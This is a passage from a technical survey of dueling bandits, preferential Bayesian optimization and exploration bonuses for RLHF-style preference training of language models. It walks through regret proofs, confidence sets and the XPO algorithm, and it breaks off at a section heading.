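where λ is a small positive number. The width of a pair, written ‖x − y‖ below and short for √((x − y)ᵀV_t⁻¹(x − y)), is large if past duels have hardly tested the difference between x and y. Suppose that λ = 1 and that in all 99 duels so far, the two options differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the others. Another such pair has width 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature has width 1.

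The error in the estimated reward gap between x and y is at most β_t‖x − y‖, where β_t is the radius of the confidence set. Two algorithms use this in different ways. Saha (2021) keeps all the plausible winners and plays the most informative pair among them. As Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, restate the rule, an option x is plausible if, against every available option y,

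$$\langle \hat\theta_t, x - y\rangle + \beta_t \|x-y\| \ge 0,$$

where θ̂_t is the vector of estimated weights. The learner then plays the two plausible options with the greatest width between them.

*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs et al., 2022) proposes an algorithm that picks a leader and then a rival. The leader a is the option with the highest estimated reward. The rival b is the option with the largest plausible lead over a, given by ⟨θ̂_t, b − a⟩ + β_t‖b − a‖.

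The two rules can choose different pairs. Suppose that options L, M and N have estimated rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and that the estimated gap could be off by up to 0.3 for L and M, 0.7 for L and N, and 0.8 for M and N. Any of the three could then be the best option. Saha's rule compares M with N, the pair whose gap is most uncertain. The rule of Bengs and colleagues compares L, the current leader, with N, because N could be ahead of L by as much as 0.2 and M by only 0.1. Their rule always shows the user the option that currently looks best, while Saha's may leave it out.

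### The proof in four steps

Both algorithms have regret of order κ·d·√T, up to logarithmic factors. The curvature factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function on the reward range. The proofs of both bounds follow the same four steps.

The first step is to show that the confidence set contains the true weights in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Deb and colleagues prove this for the radius

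$$\beta_t = \kappa\left[\tfrac12\sqrt{d \ln\!\Big(1+\frac{4L^2(t-1)}{\lambda d}\Big) + 2\ln\frac1\delta} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S\right],$$

where L and S are known limits on the lengths of the feature vectors and of θ*.

The proof codes each answer as 1 or 0, subtracts the win probability σ(⟨θ*, x − y⟩), and treats the remainder as mean-zero noise. This is valid only if both shared premises hold: some weights θ* give the true rewards (realizability), and the logistic function gives the true win probabilities. If some answers are corrupted, the noise no longer has mean zero and the confidence set may exclude θ*. The factor κ appears because the answers provide information only about errors in win probability. Where the logistic function is nearly flat, a small error in win probability can correspond to an error κ times as large in the reward gap.

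The second step uses optimism to bound the regret of a duel by the width of the chosen pair. Under Saha's rule, the best option x* is always plausible, because the confidence set contains the true weights. For any other plausible option y, the true shortfall r(x*) − r(y) is at most the estimated shortfall plus β_t‖x* − y‖. Since y is plausible, the estimated shortfall is at most β_t‖x* − y‖, so the true shortfall is at most 2β_t‖x* − y‖. This is at most 2β_t w_t, where w_t is the width of the chosen pair, because the rule chooses the widest pair of plausible options. Under the leader-and-rival rule, the shortfalls of the two chosen options similarly add up to at most 3β_t w_t. This step again needs realizability, to ensure that x* remains a candidate, but makes no further use of the Bradley–Terry model.

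The third step shows that the widths add up slowly. Each duel makes the learner more certain in the direction it tests, so the same direction cannot stay wide for long. To make this precise, the proof follows the determinant of V_t, which each duel multiplies by exactly 1 + w_t². The determinant can't grow faster than a fixed power of T, and if λ is at least 4L², it follows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2 \;\le\; 2d\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{4L^2T}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

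Neither premise enters this step. It is a fact about vectors, and it holds even if the answers are random or malicious.

The last step turns the sum of squared widths into a sum of widths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Together with the second step, this gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; 2\beta_T \sqrt{2dT\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{4L^2T}{\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

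The radius β_T contributes a factor of κ√d and the sum of widths contributes √(dT), so their product is of order κ·d·√T, which doesn't include the number of options.

Suppose there are ten features, L = S = 1, and λ = 4, so the reward range R is 2 and κ is about 9.5. With 99% confidence, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 2.2 million, which is useless because regret can't exceed 2 per round, or 2 million in total. After 100 million rounds, the bound guarantees an average regret of about 0.29 per round. κ grows exponentially with the reward range, but later work has removed it from the leading term.

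Ben Yahmed and colleagues list several related algorithms, including one that replaces the optimistic choice with random sampling of plausible weights and has the same order of regret, and another that has lower regret when the answers are less noisy. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows answers to arrive late or never. Deb and colleagues, also in 2026, require the total value of the better option in each duel to stay close to that of a trusted baseline.

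### General reward functions and the eluder dimension

If the reward is not linear in known features, the learner can search a larger class of functions, such as neural networks. Two of the four steps carry over easily. The confidence set based on log loss still works, and optimism still bounds regret by the width of a pair. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define this width as the largest disagreement about the pair's reward gap between any two functions in the confidence set. Kernel methods, common in preferential Bayesian optimization, fall between the linear case and these larger classes.

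The third step is harder because there is no matrix V_t, and so no determinant to track. The size of the function class isn't enough to replace it. For example, there might be 1,000 options and 1,000 candidate reward functions, each giving reward 1 to a single option and 0 to all others. The threshold of the confidence set depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, which is only 6.9. But a duel between two options with reward 0 rules out at most two functions, so the learner may need about 500 duels to find the good option, even if the answers contain no noise.

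Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced the eluder dimension to measure this difficulty. For duels, a new pair of options is independent of the earlier pairs, at scale ε, if two functions in the class can differ by more than ε on the new pair while their squared differences on the earlier pairs add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it, at some common scale no smaller than ε. It is of order d for linear rewards, up to a logarithmic factor, and close to 1,000 in the example with a single good option.

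The eluder dimension limits how often the chosen pair can have a large width. If the width exceeds ε in some round, two functions in the confidence set differ by more than ε on the current pair. Both functions fit the earlier answers, so their squared differences on all the earlier pairs add up to at most some limit, say 4b. If the current pair is not independent of a group of earlier pairs, the squared differences on that group must add up to more than ε². The current pair can therefore depend on at most 4b/ε² separate groups.

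But if many rounds have already had large widths, then by the definition of the eluder dimension D, some pair must depend on many separate groups. Counting these groups shows that at most (4b/ε² + 1)D rounds can have a width above ε. The k-th largest width is therefore at most about 2√(bD/k), and the widths over T rounds sum to order √(bDT). Regret again grows like √T, with bD in place of the squared constant. For linear rewards, b and D are both of order d, apart from factors of κ and logarithms, so the regret bound is again of order d√T.

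A richer class makes realizability more plausible, but it usually also has a larger D and b, which weakens the bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a result that for some classes, including logistic models with linear rewards, an eluder dimension defined over the whole class must grow with κ.

### Using a regression oracle

To find the width of a pair, these methods must search the confidence set for the two functions that disagree most about it, which is rarely feasible for a neural network. A regression oracle avoids this search. It is any procedure that predicts each answer before seeing it, then updates its model, and whose total prediction error is close to that of the best function in the class. In practice, ordinary online training of a network can serve as the oracle, although there is no proof that its error is low.

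The learner then needs a rule for turning predictions into choices. When it observes scores instead of duels, a standard rule is to play each option with a probability roughly inversely proportional to its predicted gap to the leader, so the worse an option looks, the less often the learner tries it. If the predictions are wrong about an option the learner plays often, the oracle accumulates error, which its guarantee limits. An error about a rarely played option matters only if it is large, and then even a few trials will reveal it.

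Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022) applied the regression-oracle approach to contextual dueling bandits. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe the resulting algorithm as efficient and optimal when the given function class contains the true preference matrix. This realizability assumption applies directly to the win probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't require a reward function or the Bradley–Terry model.

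Deb and colleagues use an oracle that predicts answers through the Bradley–Terry model. The leading term of their regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{K\,T\,\big(\kappa\, E(T) + \kappa^2\big)},$$

where E(T) is the oracle's excess log loss over T rounds. If E(T) grows more slowly than T, so does the regret. The eluder dimension has disappeared from the bound, but the number of options K has returned. For ten search rankings this is a small price, but if the options are all the answers a language model could write, K is astronomically large and the bound is useless.

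## Preferential Bayesian optimization

A machine with six continuous settings has infinitely many configurations, so a regret bound that grows with the number of configurations is useless. Preferential Bayesian optimization assumes that similar configurations have similar rewards, so a duel between two of them also gives information about others nearby. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (Ryzhov, 2026) lists applications such as fitting hearing aids and exoskeletons to their users, adjusting simulated smoke to match what an artist has in mind, and judging the surface finish of 3D-printed objects. Each duel takes up a person's time, so the learner often has only a few hundred duels.

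### A Gaussian process model of the reward

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The learner uses one as its initial belief, or prior, about the reward function. The kernel k(x, x′) of the process gives the covariance between the rewards of designs x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

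$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

With ℓ = 0.1, the correlation between the rewards of two designs is 0.61 at distance 0.1 and 0.01 at distance 0.3. Matérn kernels, another common family, have a smoothness parameter ν, and a smaller ν allows rougher functions.

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, the learner observes noisy scores. If the prior is a Gaussian process and the noise is normal, the posterior, or updated belief, is also a Gaussian process, with simple formulas for its mean and covariance. The learner then picks the query that maximizes an acquisition function, which rates how useful each query would be.

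With duels, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Suppose the prior for the reward gap between designs a and b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and a wins with probability Φ(gap), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If a wins, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by Φ(gap). This makes negative gaps much less plausible but leaves the relative weights of large positive gaps almost unchanged, so the posterior is skewed to the right.

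The standard remedy is the Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the posterior and places a normal distribution there with the same curvature. In the example, the approximation has mean 1.42 and standard deviation 1.67, while the exact posterior has mean 2.27 and standard deviation 1.96. The approximation puts the chance that b is the better design at 20% instead of the correct 10%, and the chance that the gap exceeds 4 at 6% instead of the correct 18%. The second error matters for optimistic algorithms, which use the upper tail to decide which designs to try.

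Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, prove that under the normal link the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalization of the Gaussian process with extra parameters for lopsidedness. They also give a way to draw exact samples from it, in computing time that grows with the cube of the number of designs, as in ordinary Gaussian process regression. They claim that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor, but support this with examples rather than a bound on its error. In their optimization tests, the exact posterior led to good designs in fewer duels and with less computing time.

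### Acquisition rules without a regret bound

In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González and colleagues apply a Gaussian process to pairs of designs to predict directly which design wins each duel. Their best guess of the optimum at any time is the model's Borda winner. They call it the Condorcet winner, which is the same design if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

They propose three rules for choosing the next duel. The first, pure exploration, picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. Picking the pair whose outcome is most uncertain would not work, because a duel between two equally good designs remains a coin flip however often the learner repeats it. The second rule, Copeland expected improvement, picks the pair expected to raise the best design's average win probability the most. This rule is very slow because the learner has to refit the model for both possible outcomes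 of every candidate duel.

In the third rule, dueling-Thompson sampling, the learner draws a function at random from the posterior and picks the design with the highest average win probability under that function. It then picks as opponent the design whose win probability against the first is most uncertain. When there is little data, the draws vary widely, so the learner explores. As the posterior narrows, the first design is increasingly often the current favourite.

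González and colleagues simulated 200 duels on each of four test functions with one or two inputs. Dueling-Thompson sampling gave the best results throughout. They ran the second rule only on the function with one input, where it kept testing too close to its current best estimate. They also tested Sparring, a bandit algorithm that treats each grid point as a separate option. On a grid of about 900 points, it had to try every point before it improved, so they ran it for 4,000 duels.

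González and colleagues gave no regret bound for these rules and left the theory to later work. Averaging over all opponents also takes a lot of computation. According to *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), methods that need this average are intractable even for problems of moderate dimension.

### What the regret bounds assume

The algorithms with regret bounds treat the reward as a fixed unknown function and estimate it by maximum likelihood with a penalty on complexity. They don't use the Bayesian posterior, so its skewed shape doesn't affect them. The kernel defines an infinite list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The norm of a reward function is the length of its weight vector, as in the linear case.

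The bounds rest on three assumptions: the learner knows the kernel, the norm of the true reward function is at most a known number B, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. If k(x, x) is at most 1, the norm bound implies that every reward lies between −B and B, so the reward range R is at most 2B. The norm bound is stricter than it looks, because a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with one of the kernels above has infinite norm with probability one.

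The proofs broadly follow the same four steps as for linear rewards, but an infinite number of features would make a bound in terms of the dimension useless. The maximum information gain γ_T takes the place of d log T:

$$\gamma_T = \max_{\text{T pairs}} \; \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + \lambda^{-1} K_T\right),$$

where K_T contains the prior covariances between the reward gaps of the T pairs, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the learner repeats a single pair whose gap has prior variance v, the expression is only ½ log(1 + vT/λ). It becomes large only if the learner can keep finding pairs whose gaps the earlier ones don't predict.

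γ_T is of order d log T for linear rewards in d dimensions and (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel. For Matérn kernels, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, so rough functions of many inputs are much harder to learn.

### POP-BO and MaxMinLCB

In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give what they describe as the first bound on total regret for preferential Bayesian optimization. Their algorithm, POP-BO, keeps a confidence set of functions based on log loss. Each round, it compares a new design with the one it introduced in the round before. The new design is the one that could lead the previous design by the most under some function in the set.

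The earlier argument from optimism bounds the new design's shortfall. The old design was the new design in the previous round, so the same bound covers its shortfall. Total regret is of order (γ_T·T)^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. In tests on simulated functions and a thermal-comfort problem, Xu and colleagues found that POP-BO matched or outperformed existing heuristics.

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause also published an algorithm in 2024, called MaxMinLCB, which chooses each duel as a game between a leader and a follower. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, describe the rule as follows. For each pair, the learner computes a lower confidence bound on the leader's win probability. The follower is the opponent for which this bound is lowest, and the leader is the design whose lowest bound is highest:

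$$x_t = \arg\max_x \min_{x'} \left[\sigma\big(\hat h_t(x,x')\big) - \beta_t\, w_t(x,x')\right],$$

where ĥ_t is the estimated reward gap, w_t the width of the pair and β_t a confidence multiplier.

The leader need not be the design with the highest estimated reward. Suppose the learner estimates that design P wins 52% of its duels with Q, give or take 10 points, and 57% with S, give or take 23. It also estimates that Q wins 55% of its duels with S, give or take 15. P's smallest lower bound on its win rate is 34%, against S, while Q's is 38%, against P. The learner therefore chooses Q as leader and P as follower.

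MaxMinLCB's regret bound is of order κ²·γ_T·√T, where κ is the curvature factor. This grows more slowly in T than POP-BO's bound, but κ² can be very large. Kayal and colleagues give the example of rewards between −5 and 5, where R is 10 and κ is about 22,000. Preference regret is at most 1/2 per round, so even if every other factor in the bound were 1, the bound would not improve on the trivial T/2 until after about 10^18 duels. POP-BO's bound may have the same problem, since Xu and colleagues don't state how it depends on κ.

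### Learning in phases

Kayal and colleagues' algorithm, MR-LPF, divides the T duels into phases. The first phase has about √T duels, and each later phase has about √(N·T), where N is the number of duels in the previous phase. With T = 10,000, the first four phases have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 duels, and a fifth has the remaining 112.

Within a phase, each duel is between the widest pair among the remaining designs. A pair's width depends on which pairs the learner has already dueled in that phase, but not on the answers. At the end of the phase, the learner fits the reward to that phase's answers alone. It then drops every design whose probability of beating some other remaining design has an upper confidence bound below 1/2.

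The proof first derives confidence intervals for the fitted win probabilities. When an algorithm uses past answers to choose pairs, the noise in those answers affects which data it collects, so the intervals must be wider by a factor of about √γ_T. MR-LPF avoids this factor because it chooses the pairs in each phase without using that phase's answers.

The learner always tests the widest pair, and testing can only reduce widths. After N duels, every remaining pair is therefore no wider than the average width of the tested pairs, each measured at the time of its duel. This average is of order √(γ_T/N). The best design survives with high probability, and any other survivor's preference shortfall against it is at most 2β times the width of the pair they form.

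If a phase of N duels precedes one of √(N·T) duels, the regret of the later phase is at most of order

$$\sqrt{N T}\;\cdot\;\beta\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T}{N}} \;=\; \beta\sqrt{\gamma_T\,T}.$$

The phase lengths are chosen to make N cancel. The first phase adds at most about √T/2 to the regret, and the number of phases grows like log log T, so the total is of order √(γ_T·T), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best known order for learning from direct scores.

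The table shows how the three published bounds grow with T, ignoring logarithmic factors. "None" means the bound grows at least as fast as T.

| Algorithm | Squared exponential kernel | Matérn, ν = 2.5, two inputs | Matérn, ν = 2.5, five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | T^0.75 | T^0.96 | none |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²·T^0.50 | κ²·T^0.79 | none |
| MR-LPF | T^0.50 | T^0.64 | T^0.75 |

### Why duels can match scores

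Duels and scores lead to the same rate, which is surprising because a duel yields at most one bit. Kayal and colleagues compare the two by imagining a judge who gives each option a noisy score but reveals only which score is higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A learner who saw both scores could work out which option won, so a duel can't be more informative than two scores.

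However, most of the extra detail in a noisy score is noise. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity. When two options have nearly equal rewards, the difference between the judge's two noisy scores has a Fisher information of 1/3 about the reward gap and the result of the duel has 1/4, so the duel keeps three quarters of the information. At a gap of 10, it keeps only about 1/7,000. MR-LPF drops poor designs early, so most of its duels are between designs with similar rewards, where a duel keeps most of the information in a pair of scores.

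Although the rates match, scores would need far fewer queries than duels if a precise instrument could measure the reward. Kayal and colleagues argue only informally that their rate is optimal, because the known lower bound is for scores with normal noise. For Matérn kernels, the rate implies that finding a design within ε of the best, in win probability, takes about ε^(−(2+d/ν)) duels. With two inputs and ν = 2.5, halving ε takes about seven times as many duels.

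### Where κ remains

The bound itself does not depend on κ, as Kayal and colleagues say, but their theorem applies only when T is at least a constant T₀ that does. The first phase has to be long enough to drop every design that loses clearly to another. After that, all win probabilities between remaining designs lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so the proof can replace κ with 6. This requires √T to be at least of order κ², so T₀ is of order κ⁴ or more. With R = 10, κ⁴ is above 10^17, which is about the number of duels MaxMinLCB's bound needs to become informative.

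The second phase also seems to keep a factor of κ, because its regret depends on the first phase's confidence intervals, whose multiplier and widths each contribute √κ. The proof uses the smaller constants of the later phases for every phase when it sums the regret. For Matérn kernels the missing term eventually becomes negligible, but for the squared exponential kernel it grows at the same rate as the main term, up to a constant. The flaw looks repairable by adding a second phase of √T duels on the designs that survive the first, so that the longer phases could start with intervals that no longer contain κ.

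A more serious problem is that the proof of the narrower confidence intervals bounds a weighted sum of the noise in the answers as if the weights were fixed. The weights depend on the fitted reward function, and therefore on the answers. Unless a further argument deals with this dependence, the saving of √γ_T isn't fully proved.

The bound also contains the square root of the logarithm of the number of designs, and a continuous space has infinitely many designs. The usual solution is to replace the space with a fine grid. With 100 values for each of six settings, the grid has 10^12 points, but the logarithm of that number is only about 28.

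### An experiment with restaurant reviews

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on Yelp restaurant reviews. They used 275 restaurants in Philadelphia, 20 users who had each reviewed at least 90 restaurants, and 2,563 reviews. Each restaurant's design was a 32-number language-model embedding of its review text, and the reward was the user's star rating, rescaled to between −3 and 3. Each run simulated 2,000 duels for a randomly chosen user, and the results are averages over 60 runs.

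MR-LPF had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB. Kayal and colleagues show the regret as curves and give no final values. MR-LPF's regret started high and fell sharply at the end of each phase, when the algorithm dropped poor restaurants. MR-LPF also did better than MaxMinLCB on simulated functions with one input.

The experiment is better evidence for the algorithm than for the theorem. The 2,563 reviews cover fewer than half of the 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant. Collaborative filtering filled in the other ratings, and no person answered a comparison. With rewards between −3 and 3, κ is about 405 and T₀ is above 10^10, so 2,000 duels are far too few for the guarantee to apply. Kayal and colleagues also tuned the confidence multiplier β separately for each algorithm, choosing 0.1 for MR-LPF. With 95% confidence, the theorem would require β to be above 70 in the first phase and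 above 9 in later ones.

### Guarantees for practical methods

Many practical methods choose the duel with the highest expected reward for the better of its two options, a rule called expected utility of the best option (EUBO). Astudillo and colleagues show that this rule is optimal when answers contain no noise and the learner has one duel left before it must choose a design. With noise, it is within an additive constant of optimal. Ryzhov notes that their theory assumes the exact posterior, whereas implementations normally use an approximation.

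Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, account for noise in this one-step calculation. For each possible duel, their rule works out the highest expected reward of any design after each answer and averages the two results. This used to require an approximation, but under the normal link the expected reward of any design x after a wins against b has an exact formula:

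$$\mu(x) + \frac{\varphi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(x),\, r(a)-r(b)\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+1}},$$

where μ is the mean before the duel, φ is the normal density, and τ is the expected gap between a and b divided by the same square root. In the earlier example, the same formula applied to the gap itself gives the exact mean of 2.27. The rule often outperformed existing ones on benchmarks. But it is exact only for the next duel, since the model of all earlier duels is still approximate. Planning one step ahead also doesn't ensure low regret over many rounds.

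Some methods for difficult problems search locally instead of over the whole space. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) use duels to estimate which direction improves the reward, or restrict the search to a region that grows and shrinks. In their tests, these local methods worked best on problems with many inputs and steep optima, while global methods remained competitive on smoother problems with few inputs. Their evidence comes from benchmarks, and a local search can settle on a design that is only the best in its neighbourhood. They describe POP-BO as the only preferential method they know of with regret guarantees, but MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF also have them. They also note that POP-BO needs direct measurements of the reward to set its kernel parameters, which is an obstacle in practice.

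In robotics, a bad design can crash the machine. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) let the user report crashes, and the learner records each crashed design as having lost to every design that didn't crash. With 20 successes and 10 crashes, this adds 200 artificial duels to the data. The method reduced crashes by 63% on synthetic functions, and they used it to tune a quadcopter's backflips, a pendulum and a balancing robot. It doesn't guarantee safety, and the regret proofs above don't cover it because the outcomes of the artificial duels are neither independent nor drawn from the Bradley–Terry model.

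Ryzhov's method is the only one of these 2026 proposals with a proved convergence rate. After each duel, it replaces the posterior with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance, and uses this as the prior for the next duel. In the earlier example, this gives a 12% chance that b is the better design, compared with the exact 10% and Laplace's 20%. Each update takes as little computation as it would with scores, but adds an error that carries over into later updates. The error tends to be smaller when the two designs are close together. The algorithm, called DOVE, therefore finds an informative pair, then chooses at random between that pair and closer pairs on the line between the two designs.

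The guarantee bounds the expected shortfall of the design the learner returns, not the regret during learning. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3d/2, the shortfall after n duels is of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−3/8) for scores. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many duels, compared with about 6 times as many scores. MR-LPF's published bound implies the faster rate for duels, but the algorithm must fix all the pairs in a phase before seeing any of their answers. It is not known whether an algorithm that updates after every duel with little computation can also achieve the faster rate.

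## Exploration bonuses for language models trained on preferences

In online RLHF, the options are all the answers a language model could write, which are too many to list. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and the main algorithms use these probabilities to estimate rewards as well as to write answers.

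Each whole answer y to a prompt x counts as one option, and the learner's policy π is the language model, which produces y with probability π(y|x). *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) instead describes writing an answer as a series of choices, one for each token. The two descriptions are equivalent for text because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result.

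### The KL-regularized objective

Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that its developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The learner maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from this model:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} \right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy, which is zero only if the two are identical. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form:

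$$\pi^\star_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*_β. Only the divergence depends on π, so the maximum is where it is zero. The same calculation shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π*_β.

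Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 1/2, and the reference policy produces the better one 1% of the time. The optimal policy produces it 1.6% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.1, and 99.6% with β = 0.05. A small β therefore lets training find answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

Regret in this setting is usually the sum of the shortfalls in J_β over all rounds, so it includes the penalty as well as the reward. Xie and colleagues note that if β is small enough, a bound on this shortfall also limits the loss of reward.

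### A policy as a reward model

The original form of RLHF has two stages. The learner fits a separate reward model to the duels, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

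Two answers to the same prompt share the term β log Z(x), so it cancels from the gap between their rewards. Every policy π therefore implies a reward gap for every pair of answers y and y′:

$$f_\pi(y,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y'|x)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(f_π(y, y′)) is the policy's predicted probability that y beats y′. DPO trains the language model to minimize the log loss of these predictions on the observed duels. This is the same maximum-likelihood fit as in other dueling problems, except that the policy replaces the reward function.

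With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one implies a reward gap of only 0.14, so it predicts that the winner wins 53% of the time. To predict 73% (a gap of 1), it must raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this factor, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a winning answer of 100 tokens, raising each token's probability by 10.5% is enough.

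### When sampling alone does not explore

In offline DPO, judges label a fixed set of answer pairs before training, and the learner fits the policy to the labeled pairs once. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to each new prompt, a judge compares them, and the learner refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large batches.

Xie and colleagues call both online methods passive exploration, because the model tries new answers only because its sampling is random. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that a policy that always gave the same answer would learn nothing from further rounds. Exploratory training instead steers the model towards answers whose rewards are still uncertain.

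Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail even with two answers and no prompt. In their example, answer a has reward 1 and answer b has reward 1/2, but the reference policy writes a with probability only

$$\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}.$$

The learner chooses between two policies, π_ref and the optimal π*_β. Online DPO starts with π_ref, so in almost every round both answers are b. Such a duel gives both policies the same loss, so the learner can keep π_ref until the answer a appears.

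The chance that a appears in a given round is at most 2ε. With constant probability, online DPO therefore stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for

$$T = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds, and the learner gets through all of them without seeing a about 37% of the time. The shortfall in this case is in fact about 0.375, most of the reward difference of 0.5 between the two answers.

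The result depends heavily on the size of β relative to the rewards. With the same rewards, the formula gives 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and fewer than two at β = 0.1, so we can learn almost nothing from the example about training with β = 0.1. If both rewards were ten times as large, β = 0.1 would again give 134,000 rounds.

The proof also assumes that the learner breaks the tie between the two policies by choosing π_ref. If it chose π*_β instead, it would solve the problem after one round. An exploration bonus is a systematic way to make that choice.

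### The XPO algorithm

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, changes online DPO in two places. The user supplies the number of rounds T, the KL weight β, a bonus weight α and a class Π of policies, such as all the settings of a network's weights. The first policy is π_ref. Each round t then has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt x_t. The current policy π_t writes one answer, y_t, and the reference policy writes the other, ỹ_t.
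2. Ask the judge which answer is better.
3. Add the duel to the data.
4. Choose the next policy by minimizing the DPO loss plus a new term:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\left\{ \alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\big(f_\pi(y_i^+, y_i^-)\big)\right\},$$

where y⁺ is the winner of each duel and y⁻ the loser.

After the last round, XPO returns the policy with the highest value of J_β, which Xie and colleagues suggest computing from validation data. Judges give no scores, so the learner would need more comparisons to estimate this value. The learner could instead return the policy from a random round, because the proof bounds the average shortfall over rounds.

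The first change from online DPO is that one answer in each duel comes from the reference policy. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both answers from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good answers. Their guarantee also holds when the second answer comes from any other fixed source, or from some sources that change, such as a random choice among all past policies.

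The second change is the sum of log π(ỹ). Since the learner minimizes the whole expression, this term rewards policies that make the reference answers less likely.

### Why the added term is optimistic

The reward that a policy implies explains why the probability of reference answers is lowered whether or not they won their duels. For any policy π, let r̃ be the reward function for which π would be optimal. For each prompt x, the highest achievable value of J_β under r̃ is then β log Z̃(x), where Z̃ is the constant in the closed form for r̃.

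Duels determine rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt, so we can choose the constant that makes the average reward of reference answers zero. Averaging the formula for the reward over reference answers then gives

$$\beta\log \tilde Z(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tilde y|x)}\right].$$

The left side is how much the best policy could improve on the reference policy if r̃ were the true reward. The right side rises as π makes reference answers less likely. XPO therefore favours reward functions that fit the duels and imply a large improvement over the reference policy. This is optimism, as in the linear case, but XPO doesn't need to construct a confidence set. The bonus weight α determines how much worse a fit XPO accepts in return for a larger implied improvement.

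In the example with two answers and β = 0.01, the first duel is almost certainly b against b, and π*_β and π_ref have equal DPO losses. But the log-probability of b is about −37.5 under π*_β and almost 0 under π_ref, so the bonus breaks the tie in favour of π*_β, and the learner writes a from the second round on.

Suppose instead that a were the worse answer. The learner would still try it, but b would win most of the duels between them. The DPO loss of the policy that favours a would rise with every duel. The bonus for that policy would rise too, so α must be small enough for the loss to outweigh the bonus. The theorem sets α proportional to β/√T.

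The bonus makes the minimization harder. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from the normalizing constant, the DPO loss is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Adding the concave bonus term can create several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in every round.

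### What the theorem guarantees

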